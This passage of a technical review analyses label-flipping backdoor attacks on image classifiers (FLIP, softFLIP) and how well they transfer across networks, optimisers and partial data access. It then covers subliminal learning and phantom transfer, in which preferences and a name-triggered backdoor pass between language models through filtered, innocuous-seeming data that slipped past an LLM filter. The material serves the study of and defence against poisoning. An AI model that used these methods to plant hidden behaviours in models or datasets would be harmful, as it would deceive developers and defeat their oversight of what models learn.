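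On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, success stopped rising at around 57%. (For 1,000 flips, the paper's appendix gives 51.8% instead of 56.0%, but success levels off with either figure.) The source class was tarantulas, and the dataset has only 500 images per class. An attacker who flips more than 500 labels must therefore flip some outside the source class, which may be why the extra flips achieved so little. The CIFAR-100 experiments used broad classes with 2,500 images each, and success kept rising.

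In all of these tests the attacker adds the trigger only to images from one source class. Jha and colleagues also built a version for CIFAR-10 that works on images of any class except the target. It reached 58.1% with 500 flips, 88.9% with 1,000 and 95.6% with 1,500, at about the same clean accuracy as before.

### What the average accuracy hides

The fall of 1.7 points in clean accuracy is concentrated in one class. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, ran FLIP on CIFAR-10 and also found an average fall of 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by as much as 13.3 points. Since CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, that one class would account for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points. An owner who checks accuracy class by class would have a good chance of noticing the fall.

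Xu and colleagues connect this to how any label-only attack works. The flipped images share some natural feature that ordinary test images also have. A victim that learns to associate the feature with deer will also misclassify some unmodified images of trucks.

Their tests of the any-class version were less favourable to FLIP than the original ones. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 consistently fell, by as much as four points. FLIP and the other label-only attacks they compared failed on MNIST, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. The failure on MNIST is surprising because the dataset is so easy to learn. Xu and colleagues suggest that plain grey digits have too few features to make up a striped trigger, an explanation that fits the poor results for the pixel trigger.

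These comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival attack, so they warrant some caution. But the design of that attack supports the same explanation. Xu and colleagues train an image generator to find a feature that some clean images already have, rather than fixing a trigger in advance. They relabel the images that show the feature most strongly, and later use the generator to add it to other images. On CIFAR-10 they reached 100% success by flipping 1% of the labels outside the target class. FLIP lets the attacker pick any trigger, but as a result it needs more flips and sometimes fails.

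### Does the choice of images matter?

FLIP is worth its complexity only if it works better than flipping the labels of arbitrary trucks. Jha and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-32 and the sinusoidal trigger. The first relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer. An earlier label-only attack reduces to this method when each image has a single label. The second ranks images by their inner product with the trigger, which measures how closely their pixels resemble it, and flips the labels of the highest-ranked ones.

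| Attack success rate | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips | 2,500 flips | 5,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trucks | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 42.9% | 94.9% |
| Most similar to the trigger | 9.2% | 17.9% | 32.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| FLIP | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% | – | – |

With 300 flips, FLIP did better (54.9%) than either alternative did with 2,500, so its advantage comes from which labels it changes. For a given number of flips, all three methods left clean accuracy at about the same level, between 89.8% and 90.0% at 1,500 flips.

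The high figures for the simpler methods at 5,000 flips are misleading. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so the random method has relabelled every one of them, and the victim learns to classify trucks as deer with or without the trigger. Clean accuracy drops to about 83%, roughly as expected for a model that gets one of ten classes entirely wrong.

On a deep network, ranking images by their resemblance to the trigger was only slightly better than chance, though it would have worked in the earlier linear example. The rule did even worse when the trigger had to work on any class. It took 20,000 label flips to reach 91.1% success, and by then clean accuracy had fallen to 56.5%.

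### How the gradients change during the search

Jha and colleagues compared three gradients for each batch to see how FLIP finds its labels. The expert's gradient came from triggered images with their false labels, the clean gradient from clean images with true labels, and the poison gradient from clean images with the soft labels found so far. At first, the poison gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient. After around 200 batches, it turned abruptly toward the expert's gradient, and the matching loss fell at the same time.

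They interpret this as the search learning to weight a batch of clean images so that their gradients add up to the expert's. No single image has to look like the trigger, which would explain why the pixel-based ranking does poorly. The flipped images also began to merge with the target class in the network's internal representations.

The turn may have been sudden because it came at about the time when images would begin to return with revised labels. One pass through the data took 225 batches in this experiment. During the first pass, most images have labels that the search has not yet changed, so the poison gradient has to be similar to the clean one. The end state, in which clean images produce a gradient close to the expert's, is better evidence for the account by Jha and colleagues than the timing is.

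### How much of the trajectory the attack needs

A victim in these experiments trains for about 39,000 steps, but the attacker has matched only single steps starting from checkpoints in the experts' first 20 epochs. Over that many steps, the previous section's worst-case bound on accumulated error is too loose to rule anything out. The attack still works, so the victim may not need to follow the expert's path.

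Jha and colleagues varied the number of experts and the length of their training, again with the sinusoidal trigger on CIFAR-10. Labels made with one expert worked nearly as well as labels made with fifty, with success rates of 80.7% versus 89.9% at 500 flips and 98.0% versus 99.6% at 1,000. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on one particular training path, since a victim with a different random start would then have been much harder to poison.

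However, the expert must be trained at least briefly. When the checkpoints came from networks with random parameters, 1,000 flips gave only 12.1%, slightly below the result for randomly chosen trucks. One epoch of training raised this to 85.0%, five epochs to 98.0% and ten to 99.5%. Training for 50 epochs made no further difference.

Jha and colleagues write that experts trained for one epoch make the attack stronger than experts trained for longer, because later checkpoints lie further from the path the victim takes. Their results support this only for very small attacks. With 150 flips, one epoch gave 17.0% and ten epochs gave 9.6%, but with 500 flips, one epoch gave 66.1% and ten gave 89.9%.

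These results suggest that the experts serve mainly to identify images that a partly trained network processes similarly to triggered ones. Jha and colleagues similarly think the flips reflect a relationship between the images and the trigger more than a match to any one training run. They base this partly on tests in which the attack often still worked when the victim used a different architecture or optimiser.

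### The 2026 replication

Dey and Islam repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with a ResNet-32 and 1,500 flips. For trucks and deer, they used the labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this part of the replication tests whether those labels work on victim models trained by another group.

| Setting | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, replication | Attack success, original | Attack success, replication |
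|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 92.38% | 92.57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sinusoidal trigger | 89.87% | 89.47% | 99.8% | 99.73% |
| Turner trigger | 89.91% | 89.94% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The sinusoidal result, an average over three victims, agrees almost exactly. Dey and Islam also ran the full method for three new pairs of classes. Success rates were 99.4% for cars labelled as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. Dogs and cats are a special case, because a model trained on true labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats. Even so, the results show that the method works beyond the pair of classes its inventors tested.

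The Turner trigger was the strongest of the three in the original experiments but failed in about two thirds of cases in the replication. Dey and Islam point out that they used a patch in one corner, whereas the published result was for patches in all four. They do not consider the two figures comparable and base none of their conclusions on this trigger.

The patch comes from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), who copied it to all four corners because random crops and flips during training can cut off or move a patch in a single corner. The victim trained on patched images in their attack, but only the expert does in FLIP, so cropping would weaken the expert's backdoor and therefore the path that the attacker tries to match. A single patch also changes only 9 pixels instead of 36, so there is less of a trigger for clean images to resemble.

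The explanation is plausible, but Dey and Islam did not run the four-corner version that would confirm it, and their Turner figure comes from a single victim. The close match between their clean accuracy and the published value, which they cite to rule out a fault in their training pipeline, is weak evidence about the attack itself, because 1,500 random label flips also leave clean accuracy at about 90%. The excellent match for the sinusoidal trigger is a better reason to trust the pipeline. The replication therefore supports FLIP only for that trigger, on one dataset and one architecture. Xu and colleagues add some independent evidence, since their runs of the attack also succeeded on CIFAR-100 and with a different network.

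## FLIP when the attacker guesses the victim's set-up wrong

FLIP's near-perfect results came from victims that shared the experts' architecture, optimiser and training images. An attacker who only supplies labels has to guess the architecture and optimiser, and may see only some of the images. Jha and colleagues therefore tested FLIP under mismatched conditions, using CIFAR-10 and the sinusoidal trigger. The table gives the results for 1,500 flipped labels. Except where noted, the experts and the victim are ResNet-32 networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the attacker uses fifty experts and sees every image.

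| Mismatch | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, except random start and batch order | 99.8% | 89.87% |
| Same, with one expert instead of fifty | 99.5% | 89.90% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 91.75% |
| Victim is a VGG-19 | 63.0% | 90.63% |
| Victim uses the Adam optimiser | 99.0% | 88.33% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 and uses Adam | 99.7% | 90.93% |
| Attacker sees 80% of the images | 98.5% | 89.98% |
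| Attacker sees 60% | 92.4% | 89.88% |
| Attacker sees 40% | 74.1% | 90.08% |
| Attacker sees 20% | 21.8% | 89.78% |
| Random trucks relabelled, for comparison | 23.0% | 90.04% |

The ten victims behind each result all trained on the same labels, so the published error margins don't include random variation in the search for those labels. Three runs of the standard attack with 500 flips, reported in different parts of the paper, gave 87.2%, 89.9% and 90.6%. A gap of three or four points at 500 flips is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

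### Random start and batch order

The attacker never knows the victim's initial parameters or batch order, but even one expert was nearly enough in the larger attacks. The number of experts mattered somewhat more in small attacks. With 300 flips, the attack succeeded 45.4% of the time with one expert, no more often with five, 59.7% with ten and 54.4% with fifty. Going from ten experts to fifty therefore didn't help, and training the extra forty would take nearly seven GPU-hours.

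### Architecture

In the table above, labels made with ResNet-32 experts work nearly as well on a ResNet-18. They work much better than labels made with ResNet-18 experts, which reached only 82.4% on a ResNet-18 victim. The next table gives attack success at 500 and 1,500 flips for the combinations Jha and colleagues tried.

| Experts | ResNet-32 victim | ResNet-18 victim | VGG-19 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
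| ResNet-32 | 87.2% / 99.8% | 60.0% / 98.0% | 23.1% / 63.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 74.5% / 95.2% | 49.0% / 82.4% | – |
| VGG-19 | – | – | 21.4% / 69.5% |

The 500-flip figures for the two ResNets are the most informative because none is close to 100%. ResNet-32 victims were easier to poison than ResNet-18 victims, by 27.2 points with one set of labels and 25.5 with the other. Labels from ResNet-32 experts beat labels from ResNet-18 experts by 12.7 points on ResNet-32 victims and 11.0 on ResNet-18 victims. If matching the experts' architecture to the victim's helped, each set of labels should have had an advantage on its own kind of network. That advantage is at most 1.7 points, well within the noise, since the 60.0% figure alone has a standard error of 6.6 points. With 1,000 flips the pattern is the same and the advantage is even smaller.

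For these two networks, the attack's success depended mostly on the victim's susceptibility, less on the choice of expert, and hardly at all on whether expert and victim matched. Jha and colleagues don't explain why ResNet-32 experts make better labels. An attacker could still try several expert architectures and keep the labels that work best on a range of test victims.

VGG-19 mostly fits this account. With up to 1,000 flips, labels from ResNet-32 and VGG-19 experts made no real difference to the result, and VGG-19 was hard to poison with either. The VGG-19 experts had a clear lead, of 6.5 points, only at 1,500 flips. Jha and colleagues also got 40% on a pretrained vision transformer, a very different kind of network, by training only its last layer on labels from ResNet-32 experts.

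Xu and colleagues got a very different result when they used FLIP to flip 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and trained five kinds of victim. The attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on a PreActResNet-18, which is a ResNet-18 with its internal operations in a different order. It succeeded 4.9% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-18 and 5.6% on VGG-19, and it also failed on an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. Xu and colleagues call FLIP "highly sensitive to the victim model's architecture" and consider it impractical for that reason. (They name the experts' architecture as PreActResNet-18 in one place and as PreActResNet-34, a deeper version, in another. If the experts were the deeper network, the 86.3% is itself a case of successful transfer.)

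Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflict:

- Xu and colleagues wanted a trigger that works on images of nine classes, while the architecture tests by Jha and colleagues used only trucks. With the same number of flips spread over more classes, the backdoor may be more fragile.
- The training recipes differ. Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 images instead of 256, a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and 100 epochs instead of 200. This can't be the whole explanation if, as seems likely, they trained the PreActResNet-18 in the same way.
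- The ResNet-18 that resisted the attack had a clean accuracy of only 83.4%, compared with about 92% for the poisoned ResNet-18 victims of Jha and colleagues. It may have been a version built for large photographs, which shrinks its input early on and would lose fine detail, such as faint stripes, from a picture of 32 × 32 pixels.

Jha and colleagues have released their labels for trucks and deer. Training Xu and colleagues' victim networks on these labels would show whether the task or the networks caused the difference in results. For now, there is good evidence that FLIP transfers between two sizes of ResNet when it targets one source class, but its transfer to other network families is in doubt.

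### Optimiser

A victim that uses Adam takes quite different steps from experts trained with SGD. The attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,500 flips. With 500 flips, it succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for an SGD victim.

Clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower for victims trained with Adam than for those trained with SGD, but the attack did not cause this gap. With only 150 flips, Adam victims already scored 90.79% and SGD victims 92.26%. Going from 150 to 1,500 flips lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points for both.

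Besides changing the optimiser, Jha and colleagues lowered the starting learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001, halved the weight decay, and cut the learning rate once during training instead of twice. The result is more impressive because the attacker was wrong about most of the training recipe, but we can't tell which of the changes caused the small losses.

The Turner trigger, the patch in each corner, worked best in the matched setting but was the more sensitive of the two to the victim's training recipe. With 500 flips, it succeeded 99.6% of the time on SGD victims and 72.7% on Adam victims. With 1,500 flips, the rates were 99.9% and 95.8%.

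Switching ResNet-18 victims to Adam made the attack stronger. With labels from ResNet-18 experts trained by SGD, success rose from 82.4% to 93.1%. At every budget above 150 flips, the best result on a ResNet-18 came from an attacker who was wrong about both the architecture and the optimiser. As with architecture, some victims seem easier to poison than others, regardless of which set-up the attacker prepared for.

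### Training data

Missing data weakened the attack far more than a wrong optimiser did. In the missing-data tests, the attacker saw a random part of the training set and could relabel only those images, while the victim trained on all 50,000. An attacker who saw 80% of the images lost little, but one who saw 20% did no better than someone who relabels trucks at random.

A 20% sample of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,000 trucks, so an attacker who flips 1,500 labels must flip at least 500 in other classes. In the full attack, by contrast, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on trucks. With 1,000 flips, the attacker could relabel every truck in the sample, which amounts to relabelling 1,000 trucks at random. The success rates are indeed almost the same, at 15.7% for FLIP and 16.2% for random flips.

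With 500 flips, the attacker can still choose the best half of the trucks in the sample, so a shortage of trucks doesn't explain why it succeeds only 10.9% of the time, compared with 87.2% for an attacker who sees all the data. The likely reason is that the images FLIP needs are scarce, and a random fifth of the data contains only about a fifth of them. For every useful truck that the attacker relabels as a deer, about four similar ones keep their true label, and the victim learns from them that such a picture is a truck.

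The intermediate results roughly fit this explanation. An attacker who sees 40% of the data has access to about 600 of the 1,500 images that the full attack would flip, and succeeds 74.1% of the time. The full attack succeeds 87.2% of the time when it flips its 500 best images. The partial attacker should do somewhat worse, because their 600 images are a random selection rather than the best.

Another possibility is that experts trained on less data are poorer guides. If Jha and colleagues kept to 20 epochs, an expert trained on a fifth of the images took about as many steps as one trained on all of them for four epochs. Five epochs were enough for a full-strength attack, so the problem is probably not too few steps, but it could be the smaller variety of images.

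Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP fails with little data. With access to 10% of the training set, it reached 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on CIFAR-100. Their label-only attack reached 90.3% and 68.2% under the same limit. The trigger in their attack is a common feature of the images, such as an overall colour cast, which appears in any sample.

These results narrow the crowdsourcing threat to attackers who handle about half of the labels or more. A group of workers who label a fifth of a dataset would gain nothing from FLIP over crude mislabelling.

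### Length of the experts' training

The attacker must also choose how long to train the experts. Jha and colleagues draw checkpoints at random from each expert's whole run, so this choice determines which part of training the labels have to match. The table shows attack success on ResNet-32 victims.

| Epochs of expert training | 100 flips | 250 flips | 500 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
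| 0 (random parameters) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 43.8% | 66.1% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 42.5% | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 29.1% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

The advantage of one-epoch experts in small attacks is of little use. With 100 flips, one epoch doubles the success rate, but the attack still fails nine times out of ten. At 250 flips one epoch and five are already level. (The 12.8% for 20 epochs looks like an outlier. Experts trained for 10 and 30 epochs gave 39.4% and 34.4% at the same budget, and the 20-epoch experts reached 54.9% with just 50 more flips.)

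Long training doesn't hurt large attacks, though it should if distance from the victim's path made later checkpoints less useful, as Jha and colleagues suggest. One reason may be that a search over 50 epochs still draws a tenth of its checkpoints from the first five. It is less clear why one epoch stops being enough for large attacks. Perhaps a barely trained network can pick out the few images that most resemble the trigger but ranks the others poorly, since going from 1,000 to 1,500 flips added less than two points.

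### Is the poison a property of the data?

Jha and colleagues conclude that the flips FLIP finds depend on the training data and the trigger rather than on one particular training process. They argue that missing data weakened the attack more than a wrong architecture, random start or batch order did.

It's hard to tell from that comparison which kind of ignorance is worse in general, because hiding four fifths of the images is a drastic change and replacing a ResNet-32 with a ResNet-18 is a mild one. The data tests also combine two handicaps, since an attacker who can't see an image can't change its label either. A fairer test would show the attacker the whole dataset but let them relabel only a fifth of it. If the attack failed just as badly, the cause would be the limit on relabeling rather than the attacker's ignorance of the data.

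The architecture results are better support. If the labels encoded the path of a particular network, they should work best on victims of that architecture, and for the two ResNets they don't. Timing also counts against the idea that victims retrace the expert's path. Xu and colleagues report that their victims needed more than 20 epochs to acquire FLIP's backdoor, and the experts in the original attack train for only 20 epochs in total. A victim that stayed close to such an expert would have the backdoor by then. (The learning rates differ, so the epochs are not strictly comparable.)

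A search over labels also has few ways to exploit the quirks of one network, because each image has only nine wrong classes to choose from, compared with 3,072 pixel values that an attacker could tune. This may be why FLIP transfers between ResNets much better than distilled images transfer to unfamiliar architectures.

The attack depends on the features that networks learn as well as on the images and the trigger. Experts with random parameters chose images no better than chance, and the ranking by pixel similarity in the previous section did only slightly better. The connection between a flipped truck and the stripes appears only in the features that a trained network uses. Networks that learn similar features will respond to the same flips, which could explain why the two ResNets behave alike. VGG-19 responded weakly even to labels made for it, so how the victim learns also matters.

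Jha and colleagues could have tested their conclusion more directly by comparing the images that different experts select. If ResNet-18 and ResNet-32 experts mostly chose the same trucks, that would be strong evidence for a fixed set of useful images. If they chose different trucks and both attacks worked, many sets of flips would have to plant the same backdoor, and a defender who found one set would learn little about the others.

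### Settings that stayed the same

Jha and colleagues did not vary the batch size or the data augmentation. Experts and victims trained from scratch used batches of 256 images with the same random crops and horizontal flips, and the victims trained for 200 epochs. In their replication, Dey and Islam kept the batch size and number of epochs, and moved only the second cut in the learning rate, from epoch 150 to epoch 125. Xu and colleagues got 86.3% with batches of 128 and 100 epochs, which suggests that neither the batch size nor the number of epochs has to match exactly, provided their experts used FLIP's usual settings.

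Augmentation is the more serious gap. Many training recipes now use mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. This would dilute both the natural stripes and the false labels that FLIP depends on, so an attacker who hadn't planned for mixup might fail.

Every label in these experiments was correct except the ones the attacker flipped. A crowdsourced dataset would also contain honest mistakes on images the attacker left alone, and it's unclear whether these would weaken the backdoor or only lower clean accuracy.

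The mismatch tests by Jha and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target, and never combined missing data with a wrong architecture or optimiser. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 57% even with everything else matched, so a much smaller drop from a wrong guess would make the attack useless there.

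## Poisoned labels and outputs from a teacher model

FLIP's attacker has to name one class for each image. In knowledge distillation, an attacker may be able to supply probabilities for every class. A developer runs a trained model, the teacher, over a collection of images and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. (This is a different technique from dataset distillation.)

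A teacher model that comes from a stranger may have a backdoor. Researchers came to regard distillation as a defence because the developer chooses the images, and none of them contains the trigger. A backdoored teacher's outputs on such images are much like a clean teacher's, so the student can learn little about the backdoor from them. Jha and colleagues found that this holds for an ordinary backdoor. Their teacher assigned 99.9% of triggered images to the attacker's class, but a student trained on the teacher's outputs for clean images did so for only 0.20%. The student's clean accuracy was 94.39%, slightly above the teacher's 93.91%.

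### softFLIP

An attacker can do much better with labels optimised for the attack. The softFLIP attack runs FLIP's label search but keeps the resulting soft labels instead of rounding them to single classes. The attacker then mixes each soft label with the true label, using weights of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ respectively. A higher $\alpha$ therefore weakens the attack and usually makes the student more accurate.

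The table shows Jha and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate first and clean accuracy second, both in per cent. In the rows marked "rounded", they turned each mixed label back into a single class.

| Network, trigger | True labels (clean accuracy) | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, sinusoidal | 92.38 | 100 / 90.04 | 100 / 90.11 | 99.9 / 90.45 | 99.0 / 91.02 | 25.3 / 91.95 |
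| Same, rounded | 92.38 | 100 / 89.82 | 99.9 / 90.00 | 99.9 / 90.25 | 99.0 / 91.08 | 29.2 / 92.21 |
| ResNet-32, Turner | 92.52 | 100 / 88.05 | 100 / 88.44 | 100 / 88.99 | 100 / 89.86 | 100 / 90.85 |
| ResNet-32, pixel | 92.57 | 44.5 / 88.02 | 38.8 / 88.62 | 31.1 / 89.10 | 5.1 / 91.64 | 0.1 / 92.04 |
| ResNet-18, sinusoidal | 94.09 | 98.7 / 92.97 | 96.0 / 93.13 | 95.6 / 93.25 | 86.1 / 93.67 | 33.6 / 93.91 |
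| Same, rounded | 94.09 | 95.2 / 92.59 | 89.7 / 92.87 | 90.0 / 93.25 | 57.3 / 93.56 | 3.9 / 94.12 |

Soft labels helped most on the ResNet-18. Flipping 1,500 labels gave 82.4% success there, at a clean accuracy of 92.17%. SoftFLIP at $\alpha = 0.6$ raised success to 95.6% and the student's clean accuracy by a percentage point. On the ResNet-32 with the sinusoidal trigger, the gain was small, and rounding the labels made almost no difference.

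For the Turner trigger, plain FLIP was the better attack. It reached 99.6% with 500 flips at a clean accuracy of 91.59%, whereas softFLIP never got above 90.85%. Jha and colleagues describe softFLIP as stronger than FLIP, but their direct comparison uses only the ResNet-18 and the sinusoidal trigger.

The weight $\alpha$ probably mixes logits, as the paper's appendix describes, rather than probabilities. If it mixed probabilities, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 would give the true class a probability of at least 0.8, and rounding would restore every true label. Yet the rounded labels still gave 99.0% success on the ResNet-32. If the true class adds 1 to its logit before weighting, rounding flips an image's label whenever its FLIP score exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. That threshold is 4 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 9 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so raising $\alpha$ works much like flipping fewer labels.

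The attacker also has to get these labels to the student. In the experiments, the students trained directly on the labels, without a teacher network. Someone who publishes a poisoned teacher would have to make it output the optimised probabilities on the developer's own images, so they would need to know many of those images in advance. The attack seems more plausible for a labelling service, which receives the images and returns probabilities.

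### Labels from a small ResNet on a vision transformer

A student need not resemble the attacker's experts. In their most extreme mismatch, Jha and colleagues made flipped hard labels with ResNet-32 experts, which have about 0.5 million parameters, and used them on a vision transformer with 86 million. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, and the victim trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10.

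The attack succeeded 14.5% of the time with 500 flips, 31.1% with 1,000, and 40.2% with 1,500. Clean accuracy was 94.27% with 1,500 flips, about one point lower than with 150. Labels from VGG-19 experts worked about as well up to 1,000 flips, but their success rate then stopped improving and was 30.7% with 1,500.

The paper doesn't report the success rate on the same transformer after flipping the labels of random trucks, which is the baseline needed to interpret these figures. Random flips had reached 23.0% on a ResNet-32, so part of the 40.2% could come from the victim becoming more likely to classify any truck as a deer. If most of the effect is real, it can't come from following the expert's path, because the victim trains only a single linear layer on fixed features, and none of its parameters corresponds to one in the ResNet. The flipped images would have to share something with triggered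 images in the transformer's features too.

### Subliminal learning and the shared start

Subliminal learning is the opposite case, in which the data look meaningless but teacher and student start with the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

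Subliminal learning is a useful test of one assumption behind trajectory matching, that the victim starts from the same weights as the expert. Nobody optimises a trajectory in the experiment or searches for numbers that would have this effect, so the result shows how much shared starting weights can matter even when the data isn't optimised.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small step. Suppose the teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one gradient step on its loss $L$, which measures how well it shows the trait. This changes its parameters by $\delta = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which may be unrelated to the trait. To first order, the student's step cannot raise $L$.

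The reasoning is short, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) give related versions of it. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The teacher's small move changes its outputs by about $J\delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its step is

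$$\Delta\varphi = \eta_S\, J^\top J\, \delta$$

and the resulting change in the teacher's loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta\varphi = -\frac{\eta_S}{\eta_T}\, \|J\delta\|^2 \le 0$$

The square appears because the same $J$ enters twice, once when the teacher's parameter change alters its outputs and once when the student's output error produces a parameter change. A student that starts from different parameters has a different matrix, $J'$, so the sign of the product is no longer fixed.

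A model with two parameters shows the difference. The trait depends on the second parameter, and the student imitates an output equal to the sum of the two. Raising the teacher's second parameter by 0.1 raises its output by 0.1. Training a student from the same starting parameters to match this output raises both of its parameters, so it acquires some of the trait. If the student were instead a network whose output is the first parameter minus the second, the same training would raise the first and lower the second, moving the student away from the trait even as its output got closer to the teacher's.

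The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, which can be zero. It also covers only steps near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* stresses that the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole training run once the teacher has moved far from that point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. Their network had ten outputs for the digits of MNIST and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Although its training included no digits or labels, the student classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10%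 for guessing.

At 78% of the steps, the student's imitation gradient pointed at least slightly in a direction that also improved digit classification. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but it was positive often enough for its effect to accumulate over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each gradient, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment causes the transfer, at least in a small network.

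### Same and different base models

Transfer between language models similarly depends on their starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, repeated the comparison with a skill that is easier to score. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% on letter counting. A Nemotron student scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3% for a control that learned from an untrained teacher. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

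The backdoor experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is closest to the distillation test by Jha and colleagues. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts that included a female name. The researchers then trained students on number sequences from these teachers, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

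So a backdoor can survive distillation on data without the trigger, although the one in the image classifier did not. One likely reason is that the teacher and student here shared a base model, while a student classifier normally starts from its own random parameters. The experiments also differed in that Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the number sequences that most strongly distinguished the teacher from the original model, and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student that saw only the chosen tokens reached at most 17.0%, with a dataset fifty times larger.

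*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that using a student with a different base model from the teacher's reduces the transfer but does not quite eliminate it. The researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen teacher had generated under an instruction to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

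A shared start is also not sufficient for transfer. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which allows only a very restricted change to each weight matrix, named the cat 87% of the time, but a student that adjusted all of its weights freely named it only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded from such failures that the effect depends on LoRA. When Feng and colleagues repeated the French backdoor experiment, full fine-tuning failed to pass on the backdoor at every learning rate they tried.

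### Why the start matters in language models

*It's Owl in the Numbers* offers one explanation. A language model has far more tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, than dimensions in which to represent them. The paper proposes that this causes some tokens to become entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student that learns to produce those numbers would then become more likely to say "owl". Models with different parameters would have different entanglements.

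*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes the numbers. The teacher's bias shifts the output arbitrarily, and the student can recover the bias from that shift only if it has the same internal structure as the teacher. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activations. This explanation fits simple preferences better than skills. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network and passed part of this ability to a student through unrelated text. A steering vector they optimised directly for the task explained 39% of the variance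 in those outputs, and the student explained 38%. When they shifted the inputs to values between the training points, the vector explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%.

These accounts differ on what the student learns, but in both the entanglement and random structure accounts, the signal depends on one set of parameters, so neither predicts strong transfer between unrelated models.

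### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) nevertheless achieved such transfer with ordinary text instead of numbers. They instructed a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered about 52,000 everyday requests. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns for the target, or that a second language model, which had been told about the attack, rated as favourable to the target. The remaining text mostly looked like plain, short answers.

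The preference passed between model families. The teachers were Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, and the main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. In one comparison, Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Gemma-3's answers after dropping a random tenth of them. When asked for its favourite in each category, the student named Reagan in 80% of answers, Catholicism in 64% and the United Kingdom in 50%.

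Three more student models trained on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers. Llama-3.1 named Reagan 74% of the time, Qwen3 96% and Gemma-4 only 6%, while control models trained on neutral answers never named him. Gemma-4, the teacher's closest relative, was the hardest to influence on this target, although for Catholicism its 38% was well above Qwen3's 12%. This pattern would be odd if transfer depended on how close a student's parameters were to the teacher's.

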